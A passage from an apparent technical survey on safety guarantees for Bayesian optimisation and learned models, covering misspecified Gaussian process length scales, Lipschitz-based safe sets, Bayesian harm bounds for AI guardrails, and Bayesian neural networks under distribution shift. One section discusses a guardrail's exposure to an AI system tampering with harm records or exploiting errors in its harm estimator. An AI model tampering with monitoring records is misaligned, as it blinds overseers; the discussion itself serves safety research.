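$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(K+\lambda I) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term penalises settings that would allow many different data sets, and the second penalises settings that fit the actual data badly.

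With one measurement, the covariance matrix is a single number, $s^2 + \lambda$, the signal variance plus the noise variance. It doesn't depend on the length scale, so all length scales fit equally well. If there is no noise, the most likely signal variance is the square of the measured value. A first measurement of 0.2 therefore gives a signal standard deviation of 0.2, and a band of $\beta = 2$ standard deviations never extends more than 0.4 from the prediction, however far away the data are.

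Two measurements only weakly constrain the length scale. Suppose they are 1 and 0.5, taken one unit apart without noise, and the signal variance is 1. The likelihood peaks at a length scale of about 1.9, but it is still about 80% of the peak at 1 and at 3, and about 60% at 0.5. One unit beyond the second measurement, the predictive standard deviation is 0.32 with the fitted length scale and 0.99 with a length scale of 0.5. The fitting procedure returns only the 1.9, so the predicted uncertainty doesn't include uncertainty about the length scale.

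Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) point out in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that such flat likelihoods are common when there are few data. Short and long length scales both explain the data, and the correct one may well be shorter than the one at the likelihood's peak. Noise makes this worse, because a jagged series of measurements can come from a short length scale with little noise or a long one with a lot.

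More data may not solve the problem if they come from the wrong places. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) gives the example of a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kind of kernel typically vary at a similar rate everywhere, so the fitting procedure uses the smoothness of one region as evidence about all the others. The measurements mostly missed the bump, and the fitted distribution concentrated on length scales well above the true one, even though the prior favoured short ones. A band of two standard deviations failed to contain the function, and averaging over many plausible length scales did not help. In safe exploration, data come only from settings already believed to be safe, so they can miss a sharp drop into danger in the same way.

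*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that many projects in safe Bayesian optimization, including the quadrotor work, kept their kernel settings fixed instead of fitting them, because researchers had reported safety violations caused by wrong settings. The review adds that it is not always clear how to choose these settings for a truly unknown function. A fixed length scale can also be wrong. In experiments on tuning the tilt and beam width of antennas, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) found that changing the length scale to 4 led to more exploration but raised the risk of trying unsafe antenna settings.

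Newer theory still mostly requires the right kernel. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows for more kinds of noise, but its algorithm needs the kernel and the RKHS norm as inputs. Tokmak and colleagues ran their algorithm on an artificial function, using a different kernel from the one that generated it. The algorithm explored safely, but they have no guarantee for this case.

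### Length scales that are too short or too long

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe show that for the squared exponential kernel the band stays valid if the length scale in use is shorter than the true one. A shorter length scale allows every function that the longer one allows, as well as more complicated ones. If the length scale is too long, the true function may lie outside the set of allowed functions, and then the proof no longer applies.

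Their proposition states that the band holds "without change" when the length scale is too short, but this needs a correction. The norm depends on the kernel and can grow when the length scale shrinks. For the function with value 1 at two inputs, the smallest possible norm rises from 1.03 to 1.35 when the kernel value between them falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A result that Berkenkamp and colleagues take from earlier work limits the growth. When the length scales shrink from $\ell_i$ to $\ell_i'$, the norm grows by at most the factor

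$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\ell_i/\ell_i'}.$$

Shortening the length scale from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the norm by up to 1.6 with one input and by up to 98 with ten. The band is therefore safe with a short length scale only if the norm bound holds for the kernel in use. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) uses the same factor and finds that enlarging the norm bound by it has essentially no effect on a guarantee about optimisation performance. SafeOpt, however, more often fails to get started with a larger norm bound.

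Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also tested both errors. They generated 50 functions on the interval from −1 to 1, drew 10,000 data sets for each, with 50 measurements per set and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and checked whether the band contained the whole function. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, it always did. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, the band failed more often than the nominal rate for some functions. This happened for 2 of the 50 functions at a nominal failure rate of 10%, 6 at 1%, 12 at 0.1% and 13 at 0.01%.

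The overlong length scale also reduced the multiplier, which was 4.16 at a promised failure rate of 1%, compared with 4.45 in the other experiment. The determinant measures how informative the measurements are, and it is smaller when the kernel relates them more strongly, so one wrong setting reduced both parts of the margin.

These failures appeared only when the test functions were generated by giving random weights to a fixed set of basis functions. With the more usual method of adding up randomly placed kernels, no function left the band more often than the stated rate. A test that uses the more usual method can therefore pass even when the kernel is wrong.

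### A band for a kernel with a known error

For length scales that are too long, and for other kinds of wrong kernel, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe prove a separate theorem. Suppose the kernel in use, $k$, and the true kernel, $\tilde k$, never differ by more than $\tilde\varepsilon$ at any pair of inputs. With $N$ measurements the band then has the half-width

$$\tilde\beta_N \sqrt{\sigma_N^2(x) + S_N^2(x)} + C_N(x)\,\|y\|,$$

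where $S_N$ and $C_N$ are terms that one can calculate from $\tilde\varepsilon$, the kernel and the inputs. The theorem also raises the noise variance in the multiplier from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + N\tilde\varepsilon$. Unlike the ordinary band, this one depends on the measured values, and it keeps some width even where the spread is zero.

Using the theorem requires a bound on the noise, a bound on the function's norm under the true kernel, and the value of $\tilde\varepsilon$. Measurements of the function don't directly provide any of these. An engineer who knows a range that contains the true length scale can calculate $\tilde\varepsilon$ from it, but a range taken from the fitted settings is no more reliable than the fit.

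The band is also extremely wide. In the experiment with the overlong length scale, it contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. The example function that Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe plot has a norm of 2, so if its prior variance is 1, the norm alone guarantees that it stays between −2 and 2, without any measurements. The band is so wide because kernels with length scales of 0.2 and 0.5 differ by up to 0.59 at some distances. With 50 measurements, this makes $N\tilde\varepsilon$ about 30, while the true noise variance is 0.25. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe call this "some conservatism", which understates it. The theorem may still be useful for very small kernel errors.

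### A confidence region for the settings

Capone and colleagues get the range of length scales from the data. They start with a prior probability distribution over the length scales and update it with the marginal likelihood. Then they look for the smallest range, from $\ell'$ to $\ell''$, that contains the true length scales with probability $1-\delta$. Their band takes its prediction from the fitted length scales $\ell_0$ and its spread from the shortest ones in the range:

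$$|f(x) - \mu_{\ell_0}(x)| \le \gamma\Big(\beta_{\max} + \frac{2\|y\|}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\Big)\,\sigma_{\ell'}(x), \qquad \gamma = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\ell_i''/\ell_i'}.$$

$\beta_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier needed for any length scale in the range. The factor $\gamma$ makes the spread for the shortest length scale at least as large as for any other, and the term with $\|y\|$ allows for the difference between predictions at different length scales. If each multiplier is valid with probability $1-\rho$, the band contains the function everywhere with probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$.

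For the earlier measurements of 1 and 0.5, suppose the range runs from 0.5 to 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta_{\max}$ is 2. The multiplier is then about 60, which makes the band too wide to be useful for decisions. Capone and colleagues also found that the multiplier takes very high values, and in their experiments they replaced all of it with $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. They therefore tested the idea of using the shortest plausible length scale, but without the theorem's guarantee.

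The method was compared with a plain Gaussian process, which uses the fitted settings, and a fully Bayesian one, which averages predictions over many plausible settings. All three used the same scaling factor. The table shows how often test values fell outside the band.

| Data set and number of training points | Shortest plausible length scale | Plain | Fully Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
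| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide, 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

The new band was never worse than the others and was far better on the robot arm, where the plain version still did poorly with 10,000 points. But a safety proof needs a band that, with high probability, misses nothing, and on the house prices the new band missed a fifth to a third of the values. Some of these misses may be due to noise, because the test uses measured values while the theorem concerns the underlying function. The test points were also drawn at random from the same data sets as the training points, which is an easier test than predicting what happens when a policy moves outside the training data.

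In a second experiment, Capone and colleagues simulated a one-link robot arm and designed its controllers from only 10 measurements. Across 100 runs with different starting positions, the controller based on their spread kept the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of the tracking error below the target, while the controllers based on the other two versions did not.

The theorem assumes that the function was drawn from a Gaussian process whose length scales were drawn from the engineer's prior. Capone and colleagues consider this assumption mild and common in control, but they know of no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a bounded norm, the case SafeOpt addresses. The function with one bump, for example, is very improbable under the Gaussian process, so the updated distribution concentrates on length scales that are too long, and a region containing 95% of that distribution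 can exclude the true length scale. Engineers can still use the region as a check before deployment. If the decision changes when they replace the fitted length scale with the shortest one in the region, the data are not sufficient to support it. An undetected bump remains possible even if the decision does not change.

### Why good optimisation is not enough

Some algorithms have guarantees for unknown or wrong kernels, but the guarantees concern regret, which is the total shortfall, over all trials, between the best possible score and the scores the algorithm achieved. An algorithm performs well by this measure if its average shortfall approaches zero, which can happen despite a limited number of very bad trials, even though one such trial can be a safety failure.

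Berkenkamp and colleagues start with a length scale as large as the whole input region and a norm bound of 1. As trials accumulate, they shorten the length scale and raise the norm bound, so that the band eventually contains the true function. Until then the band may miss the function, and their proof assigns a constant loss to each of those trials. One schedule they mention divides the initial length scale by $\log t$ after $t$ trials. If the true length scale is a fifth of the initial one, the schedule takes 148 trials to reach it, and during that time a safety rule based on the band could approve dangerous settings. They recommend faster schedules in practice, but these also start with the most overconfident band. Safety would require starting with the shortest plausible length scale and then lengthening it, but the bump example shows why we cannot determine from data alone when lengthening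 it is safe.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from some function that the kernel and norm bound allow. If $\varepsilon$ is known, they add $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ to the multiplier. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and 20 measurements, this adds about 4.5. A safety rule could use this wider band, plus another $\varepsilon$ for the difference between the two functions, but the engineer would have to know $\varepsilon$ beforehand.

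Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not need $\varepsilon$. It repeatedly tries the setting with the largest spread, then uses a confidence band that may be wrong to discard settings that appear worse than the best. It may discard the best setting this way, but they prove that a nearly optimal one always remains, which is enough for low regret. The algorithm has no safe set, and in each phase it deliberately tries the settings it has the least information about. The regret guarantee also allows an average loss per trial proportional to $\varepsilon$, and they show that no algorithm can avoid this in general. If a machine operates close to its safety threshold, a loss of that size can be enough to cross it.

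## Lipschitz constants and correct priors: two assumptions that data cannot confirm

A safety rule built on a Gaussian process band needs the right kernel, length scale and norm, and measurements from the safe region may not reveal any of them. Fiedler and colleagues therefore remove the band from the safety rule in their variant of SafeOpt, called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization). Its safety depends on two numbers the user supplies: the Lipschitz constant $L$, which SafeOpt also uses, and a bound $E$ on the size of the measurement noise.

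### A safe set without the band

Suppose the last trial, at setting $x_{t-1}$, returned the score $y_{t-1}$. LoSBO adds a new setting $x$ to the safe set if

$$y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1}, x) \ge h.$$

With a threshold of 10, a slope limit of 4, noise of at most 0.1 and a measured score of 14, the rule counts every setting within 0.975 units of the measured one as safe.

The proof takes one line. The noise is at most $E$, so the true score at $x_{t-1}$ is at least $y_{t-1} - E$. The score falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which gives

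$$f(x) \ge f(x_{t-1}) - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h.$$

The starting settings are safe by assumption, and each round adds only safe ones, so every trial is safe. This guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$ and holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are correct.

LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process, but only to choose which safe setting to try next. A small multiplier or too long a length scale can slow the search without making it unsafe, so users can tune the multiplier during the run. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, although they did not see one.

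In their experiments, LoSBO had no violations and closed 90.9% of the gap between the threshold and the maximum, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with the true norm. They also ran both algorithms with a length scale four times too long. SafeOpt then had violations in 12.57% of runs on average, even with the valid formula for the multiplier. The figure they give for the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs, is lower than this average, so one of the two must be wrong. The wrong length scale does not affect LoSBO's guarantee.

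These experiments do not test whether a user could find $L$, because Fiedler and colleagues computed it from the true function, as in the SafeOpt runs. They also knew the largest possible noise and set $E$ to twice that value. Without the doubling, a safe setting close to the threshold could return a noisy score below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

### Why engineers can judge these numbers more easily

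Fiedler and colleagues argue that users of the algorithm can relate a slope limit and a noise limit to what they already know about the machine. Control engineers have long built error bounds from these two limits. The proof also works when the noise limit varies with the setting or the time, and when the limit on change follows a curve instead of a straight line.

Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so no noise limit $E$ can make the guarantee certain. If $E$ is three standard deviations, about 0.135% of measurements will be too high by more than $E$, and about 2.7% of 20-trial runs will include at least one such measurement. Engineers can study the noise by measuring one safe setting many times, but they can't learn anything about $L$ this way.

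### Two measurements and a hidden dip

Suppose a function of one variable has a safety threshold of −1, and noise-free measurements at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ both return 0. LoSBO certifies as safe every point within $1/L$ of a measurement. With $L = 2$ the regions around the two measurements meet at 0.5, so LoSBO certifies the whole interval between them, as it does for any smaller $L$.

Now suppose the correct limit is 3. The function could fall at a rate of 3 from $x = 0$ to the midpoint and rise again at the same rate, and both measurements would still be 0. It would reach −1.5 at the midpoint and lie below the threshold between 1/3 and 2/3.

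The same construction works for any number of noise-free measurements $y_i$ at inputs $x_i$. Choose any $L'$ at least as large as the steepest slope between two of them. The function

$$g(x) = \max_i \big[\, y_i - L'\,d(x, x_i) \,\big]$$

passes through all the measurements and never changes faster than $L'$. Data can therefore show that a proposed $L$ is too small, but never that it is large enough. The RKHS norm has the same problem, so LoSBO's advantage is that engineers understand the number they are guessing.

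Dense measurements make the guess easier. If neighbouring measurements are 0.01 apart and all return 0, a dip to −1 between them requires a slope of at least 200, which an engineer may be able to rule out. But such data are rarely available in safe tuning, because every measurement is a run of the real machine and must be safe.

The data can also contradict $L$ too late. If two measurements differ by more than $L\,d + 2E$, one of the limits must be wrong. In the example, an engineer who chose $L = 2$ finds this out by trying the midpoint and measuring −1.5, after the violation has happened. LoSBO would probably pick that setting early, since the Gaussian process is least certain there.

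### Attempts to estimate the slope limit

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on $L$ without sampling every input, because $L$ is the largest slope over all of them. The paper instead constructs a lower confidence bound that approaches $L$ as data accumulate, and suggests using it as an estimate. Lowering the confidence level makes this estimate exceed $L$ more often. But a lower bound with 10% confidence only has to lie below $L$ at least 10% of the time. It could lie below $L$ every time, so it doesn't guarantee the upper bound that a safety rule needs.

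Another method computes the steepest slope in the data and subtracts what noise could have contributed. For noise of at most $\varepsilon_v$ in the outputs and $\varepsilon_s$ in the inputs, *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses

$$\hat L = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_{j \ne k} \frac{|y_j - y_k| - 2\varepsilon_v}{\|s_j - s_k\| + 2\varepsilon_s}\Big\}.$$

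Without noise, this gives 0 for the two measurements in the example. The paper claims that, given enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. It supports this with a learning-theory result that about 461 random samples are enough to be 99% confident that at most 1% of new cases from the same distribution break the estimated limit. That result limits how often a steeper slope occurs but not how steep it is, so a narrow, very steep drop could fall entirely within the remaining 1%.

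*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers the worst case, in which the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point. A good estimate then needs two samples close to that point, on opposite sides of it and roughly in line with the slope. For $n$ uniform random samples of an input with $n_q$ dimensions, the chance of failing to get such a pair is at most

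$$3\exp\big(-n\,\kappa\,\delta^{2n_q - 1}\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance and $\kappa$ a constant that depends on the dimension. If $\delta$ is 0.1, going from one dimension to three multiplies the number of samples needed by 10,000, before counting the change in $\kappa$. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also samples the whole input region uniformly, and rounds its estimate up to the next value on a grid of candidate constants. The estimate becomes large enough after a finite number of samples, but the user cannot tell when that has happened.

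Random samples from the whole region would include unsafe settings. Fiedler and colleagues reject methods that estimate $L$ this way when a single violation is unacceptable, because the measurements used for the estimate already have to be safe. Sampling only the known safe region avoids the danger but doesn't measure the slope outside that region, where $L$ is needed.

The control problem from Tokmak and colleagues, in which a constant $a$ multiplies the state at every step, shows how wrong a Lipschitz constant $L$ estimated from data can be. If the state starts at 1, the cost, which is the sum of the squared states, is $1/(1-a^2)$. The slope of this cost is about 50 at $a = 0.9$ and about 5,000 at $a = 0.99$, and the cost is infinite at $a = 1$. An engineer who has measured settings up to 0.9 might add 10% to the steepest slope and still get an $L$ that is too small by a factor of 90 at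 0.99. No finite $L$ is correct for every $a$ at which the state shrinks to zero.

### Limits from physics and simulation

Fiedler and colleagues say that physical knowledge or a detailed simulation can sometimes supply $L$, but they leave practitioners to judge each case. For example, physics can supply it when a vehicle approaches a wall at speed $v$ and starts to brake 30 metres away with deceleration $b$. The score is the distance left when the vehicle stops, $30 - v^2/(2b)$, and its slope with respect to speed has magnitude $v/b$. If the speed never exceeds 15 metres per second and the deceleration is at least 5 metres per second squared, the score falls by at most 3 metres for each extra metre per second of speed.

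The limit is only reliable if the assumed deceleration is correct. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, and a trial at 8 metres per second would end 14 metres from the wall. With $L = 3$ and a threshold of 2 metres, LoSBO would treat speeds up to 12 metres per second as safe. At that speed the vehicle needs 36 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall.

Physics still helps here because it replaces a claim about every possible speed with a formula and one constant, the deceleration. Engineers can measure that constant on the same surface and up to the same speed, but on open ground, where a long stop does no harm. In the control problem above, no such constant limits the slope.

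A simulator lets engineers try dangerous settings, so they can estimate the slope over the whole region. They still need to know how far the simulator differs from the machine. A simulator that assumes a dry road gives a slope of 3 for the vehicle, no matter how many speeds they simulate.

### A bound on harm over plausible hypotheses

A safety rule can consider many complete hypotheses about the world and act on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible, instead of limiting the slope of one function. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for guardrails on AI systems, which here are checks that reject an action at run time if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each hypothesis assigns it a probability for every action.

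They explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average forecast can be too low if the correct member is in the minority, but the highest forecast never is.

In practice some theories fit the data better than others. The system starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis $\tau$ and updates it to a posterior by Bayes's rule. It then ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and everything ranked above it. The harm bound is the highest forecast among those it keeps. Suppose there are three hypotheses:

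| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average forecast, weighted by posterior probability, is about 1.7%. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the system keeps A and B, and the bound is 5%. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 60%.

The proof that the true hypothesis survives this selection uses a fact about its posterior probability. The inverse of that probability does not rise on average as data arrive. A standard inequality then says that it has at most a chance $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis therefore always keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of its prior probability $P(\tau^*)$. If

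$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*),$$

it stays in the selected set, and the highest forecast in the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This holds at all times and for all actions, even when the system's own choices determine which data it sees.

A second version of the bound assumes independent data from a fixed distribution. It selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and forecast of harm, and uses that hypothesis's forecast as the bound. This is valid once there are enough data, but the theorem does not give the amount required.

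Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a game with ten actions. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each action, and the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the best actions are also the dangerous ones. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The system gives all 1,024 possible vectors the same prior probability, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005.

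With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent with $\alpha$ near 1 because it rejected few actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. Intermediate values gave results similar to the plain average forecast. Explosions were frequent even when the guardrail used the true hypothesis and allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions in a row have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

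The true vector was always among the 1,024, just as LoSBO always received a correct $L$. The game therefore tests how conservative the bound is when its main assumption holds.

### When the true hypothesis has no prior weight

If the prior gives the true hypothesis no probability, no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition, and Bayes's rule can never raise its probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen with a fair coin. The prior contains two hypotheses, a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and one that lands heads with probability $1-p$, each with weight one half. The logarithm of the ratio between their posterior probabilities is

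$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \times (\text{heads} - \text{tails}).$$

For a fair coin this is a random walk, so the posterior never settles. It repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each of the two wrong hypotheses.

With $p = 0.9$, each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds by 9. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds in favour of the 0.9 hypothesis are about 3.5 billion to one. If tails means harm, the chance of harm is 10% under that hypothesis and 90% under the pessimistic one, but the pessimistic hypothesis has such a small posterior probability that any practical $\alpha$ excludes it. A guardrail that allows up to a 20% chance of harm would therefore approve an action that does harm half the time.

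This particular error is easy to detect. If the coin really landed heads 90% of the time, 55 heads in 100 tosses would be more than 11 standard deviations below the expected number. Bayes's rule does not reveal this because it only compares the hypotheses with each other, but an engineer can check the leading hypothesis against the data.

Such checks fail when a hypothesis is wrong only about situations that have not occurred. Bengio and colleagues describe two hypotheses that agree on every observation so far, one predicting when harm occurs and the other predicting when the monitoring system records harm. While the recording works, the data do not change the ratio of their probabilities. If the recording fails, the evidence favours the hypothesis about records, which is wrong. Before that, the selected set very probably contains both hypotheses if $\alpha$ is small enough, so a system could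 treat tampering with the records as a harm and avoid it. This protection requires a prior that includes both hypotheses.

The slope example works the same way. A user who sets $L = 2$ has in effect given zero probability to every steeper function, including the one that dips to −1.5. The allowed functions fit both measurements perfectly, so no check of fit would reveal a problem.

Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior can still concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth even when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Closeness here depends on the probabilities that hypotheses assign to the observations, so a hypothesis can predict ordinary observations almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

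### Open problems and a later version

Bengio and colleagues list six problems to solve before their bound can serve as a working guardrail. First, a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still forecast harm from harmless actions, so a guardrail using the bound may block far too many of them. The next three problems are computational: estimating the posterior, finding the pessimistic hypothesis quickly enough for each decision, and handling hypotheses too large to write out in full. Bengio and colleagues suggest bounds based on partial explanations, which might also remove the need for one hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly. The fifth problem is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. The last is error in the learned estimator, which a system proposing actions might learn to exploit.

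In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take up the last problem. They describe a system trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language, with no reward for the effects of its answers. The training data distinguish the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted harm from giving it exceeds the harm from giving none by more than a threshold. They prove that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that makes the guarded system dangerous.

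The theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by actual outcomes. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a wrong model class, and it excludes harm from such honest mistakes. In the coin example, a predictor that reported a 10% chance of harm would match the posterior exactly and count as accurate. The later work therefore addresses whether a trained system reproduces the posterior, and leaves open whether the true hypothesis has prior weight.

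### Models that are assumed to be calibrated

Safety proofs in model-based reinforcement learning often make a similar but less visible assumption, that the model is "well-calibrated". SOOPER's proof assumes this for every state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) requires it only along certain paths.

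Their method gives the system a trusted backup policy and a region in which that policy can keep it safe indefinitely. Whenever the learned policy proposes an action, Gaussian process models predict ellipsoids that should contain the true states after that action and the $N$ steps of the backup policy that follow it. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the system is predicted to return to the backup region, the system takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

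The theorem assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some multiplier $\beta$ satisfies

$$\|f(x_t, u_t, w_t) - \mu_t\|_1 \le \beta\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t)$$

for every step $t$ and every disturbance $w_t$. Here $f$ is the true next state after action $u_t$ in state $x_t$, $\mu_t$ is the predicted state and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t)$ is the total predicted variance. The condition only says that some $\beta$ exists, while the algorithm uses a fixed multiplier from the normal distribution, about 4.3 for a tolerance of 0.00001 per step. The algorithm does not check whether that is enough. Goodall and Belardinelli write that Gaussian processes typically meet the condition under the usual regularity assumptions, but they fit the kernel settings to the data, so the difficulties with fitted length scales apply here too.

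In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, the method was perfectly safe at the end of training in all ten simulated environments, with five runs in each. They attribute violations early in training to models that were not yet well calibrated, but the method does not indicate when the models have become well calibrated. In the hardest environment, a hopping robot, the backup policy took over at every step, so the perfect record there shows that the backup policy is safe but is little evidence about the model.

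Because the condition covers only the recovery paths, engineers can test part of it. Each time the backup policy takes over, they can compare the path it follows with the predicted ellipsoids. But the backup policy takes over only after the method has refused an action, and the dangerous errors occur when the method allows one. In those cases, the data usually include only the first step of the predicted path.

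## Bayesian neural networks sampled accurately and tested on shifted images

A Bayesian neural network requires the engineer to choose a prior over its weights, but not a kernel or a norm bound. The posterior is that prior times the probability of the data given the weights, divided by a constant, and computing the constant means integrating over every possible setting of the weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), a short introduction to the field, lists two ways to avoid this integral. Sampling methods draw sets of weights whose frequencies eventually match the posterior. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and fits it to the posterior as closely as the family allows. Dropout, which takes less computation, switches off random units during training and again at prediction time, and uses the variation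 between runs to estimate uncertainty.

If any of these methods gives a poor spread, its defenders can blame the approximation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram, Hoffman and Wilson tried to rule out that explanation by sampling the posterior as accurately as their computers allowed.

### Sampling the posterior directly

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a set of weights $w$ as the position of a ball on a landscape. The height of the landscape is

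$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

so probable weights lie in the valleys. The unknown constant would only raise or lower the whole landscape, and the method never needs it. Each round has four steps.

1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum $m$ from a normal distribution.
2. Follow its motion for a fixed length in many small steps. Each step requires the slope of the landscape, computed on the whole training set.
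3. Compare the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.
4. Record the weights and start again.

If the steps were infinitely small, the energy would not change and every move would be accepted. Step 3 corrects for the error that finite steps introduce. The first rounds still depend on the starting point, so users discard them.

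The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a 20-layer network. Izmailov, Vikram and their co-workers ran three separate chains on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and kept 720 sets of weights. The computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the training data, whereas 300 are enough for ordinary training on these images. This is impractical for a product, but the purpose was to find out what methods that need less computation are approximating.

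They then tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on copies corrupted by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. The table shows the share of images classified correctly.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99% |

On ordinary images, the sampled posterior was 6 points more accurate than the single network and 1 point more accurate than the ensemble. On corrupted images, it lost its lead over the single network and fell 6 points behind the ensemble. Some kinds of corruption hurt it much more than the average. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people can still recognise easily, the sampled posterior got 44% right and the single network 69%.

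The sampling was also imperfect. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the published samples and found that the three chains differed in accuracy by up to 8% on certain corruptions, far more than accuracy varied within a chain. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption considered. The chains had therefore not all reached the same distribution, and part of the poor result may still come from the sampler. Stronger evidence against the posterior itself comes from an explanation that does not depend on the sampler.

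### Weights that the training data never test

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) starts from images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training example. The first-layer weights that multiply these pixels therefore have no effect on how well the network fits the data. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is exactly their prior. Ordinary training instead looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, so with a prior centred on zero it pushes these weights to zero.

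A network with one unit and two inputs is enough to show the consequences. Suppose it predicts a cost

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2),$$

where $x_2$ is the reading of a tilt sensor on a robot. All the data come from a flat floor, so $x_2$ was always zero. The data determine $w_1 = 1$ almost exactly and contain no information about $w_2$, which keeps its prior, a normal distribution around zero. The table gives the predictions at $x_1 = 1$ for two widths of that prior.

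| Tilt reading $x_2$ | Ordinary training | Average and spread, prior standard deviation 1 | Average and spread, prior standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 ± 0.87 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.76 ± 2.08 | 1.00 ± 0.30 |

All three models make the same predictions on the flat floor, so no test there can distinguish them. On a slope, the wide prior adds random noise to the prediction. It also shifts the average prediction, because the unit cuts off negative values but not positive ones. If tilt doesn't affect the cost, ordinary training is right and the Bayesian average is wrong.

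The cut-off matters. In a model that is linear in its weights, such as Bayesian linear regression or a Gaussian process, the average would stay at 1 and only the spread would grow, as Izmailov and colleagues prove in an appendix. This behaviour is desirable for a safety margin, but neural networks lack it because they are not linear in their weights.

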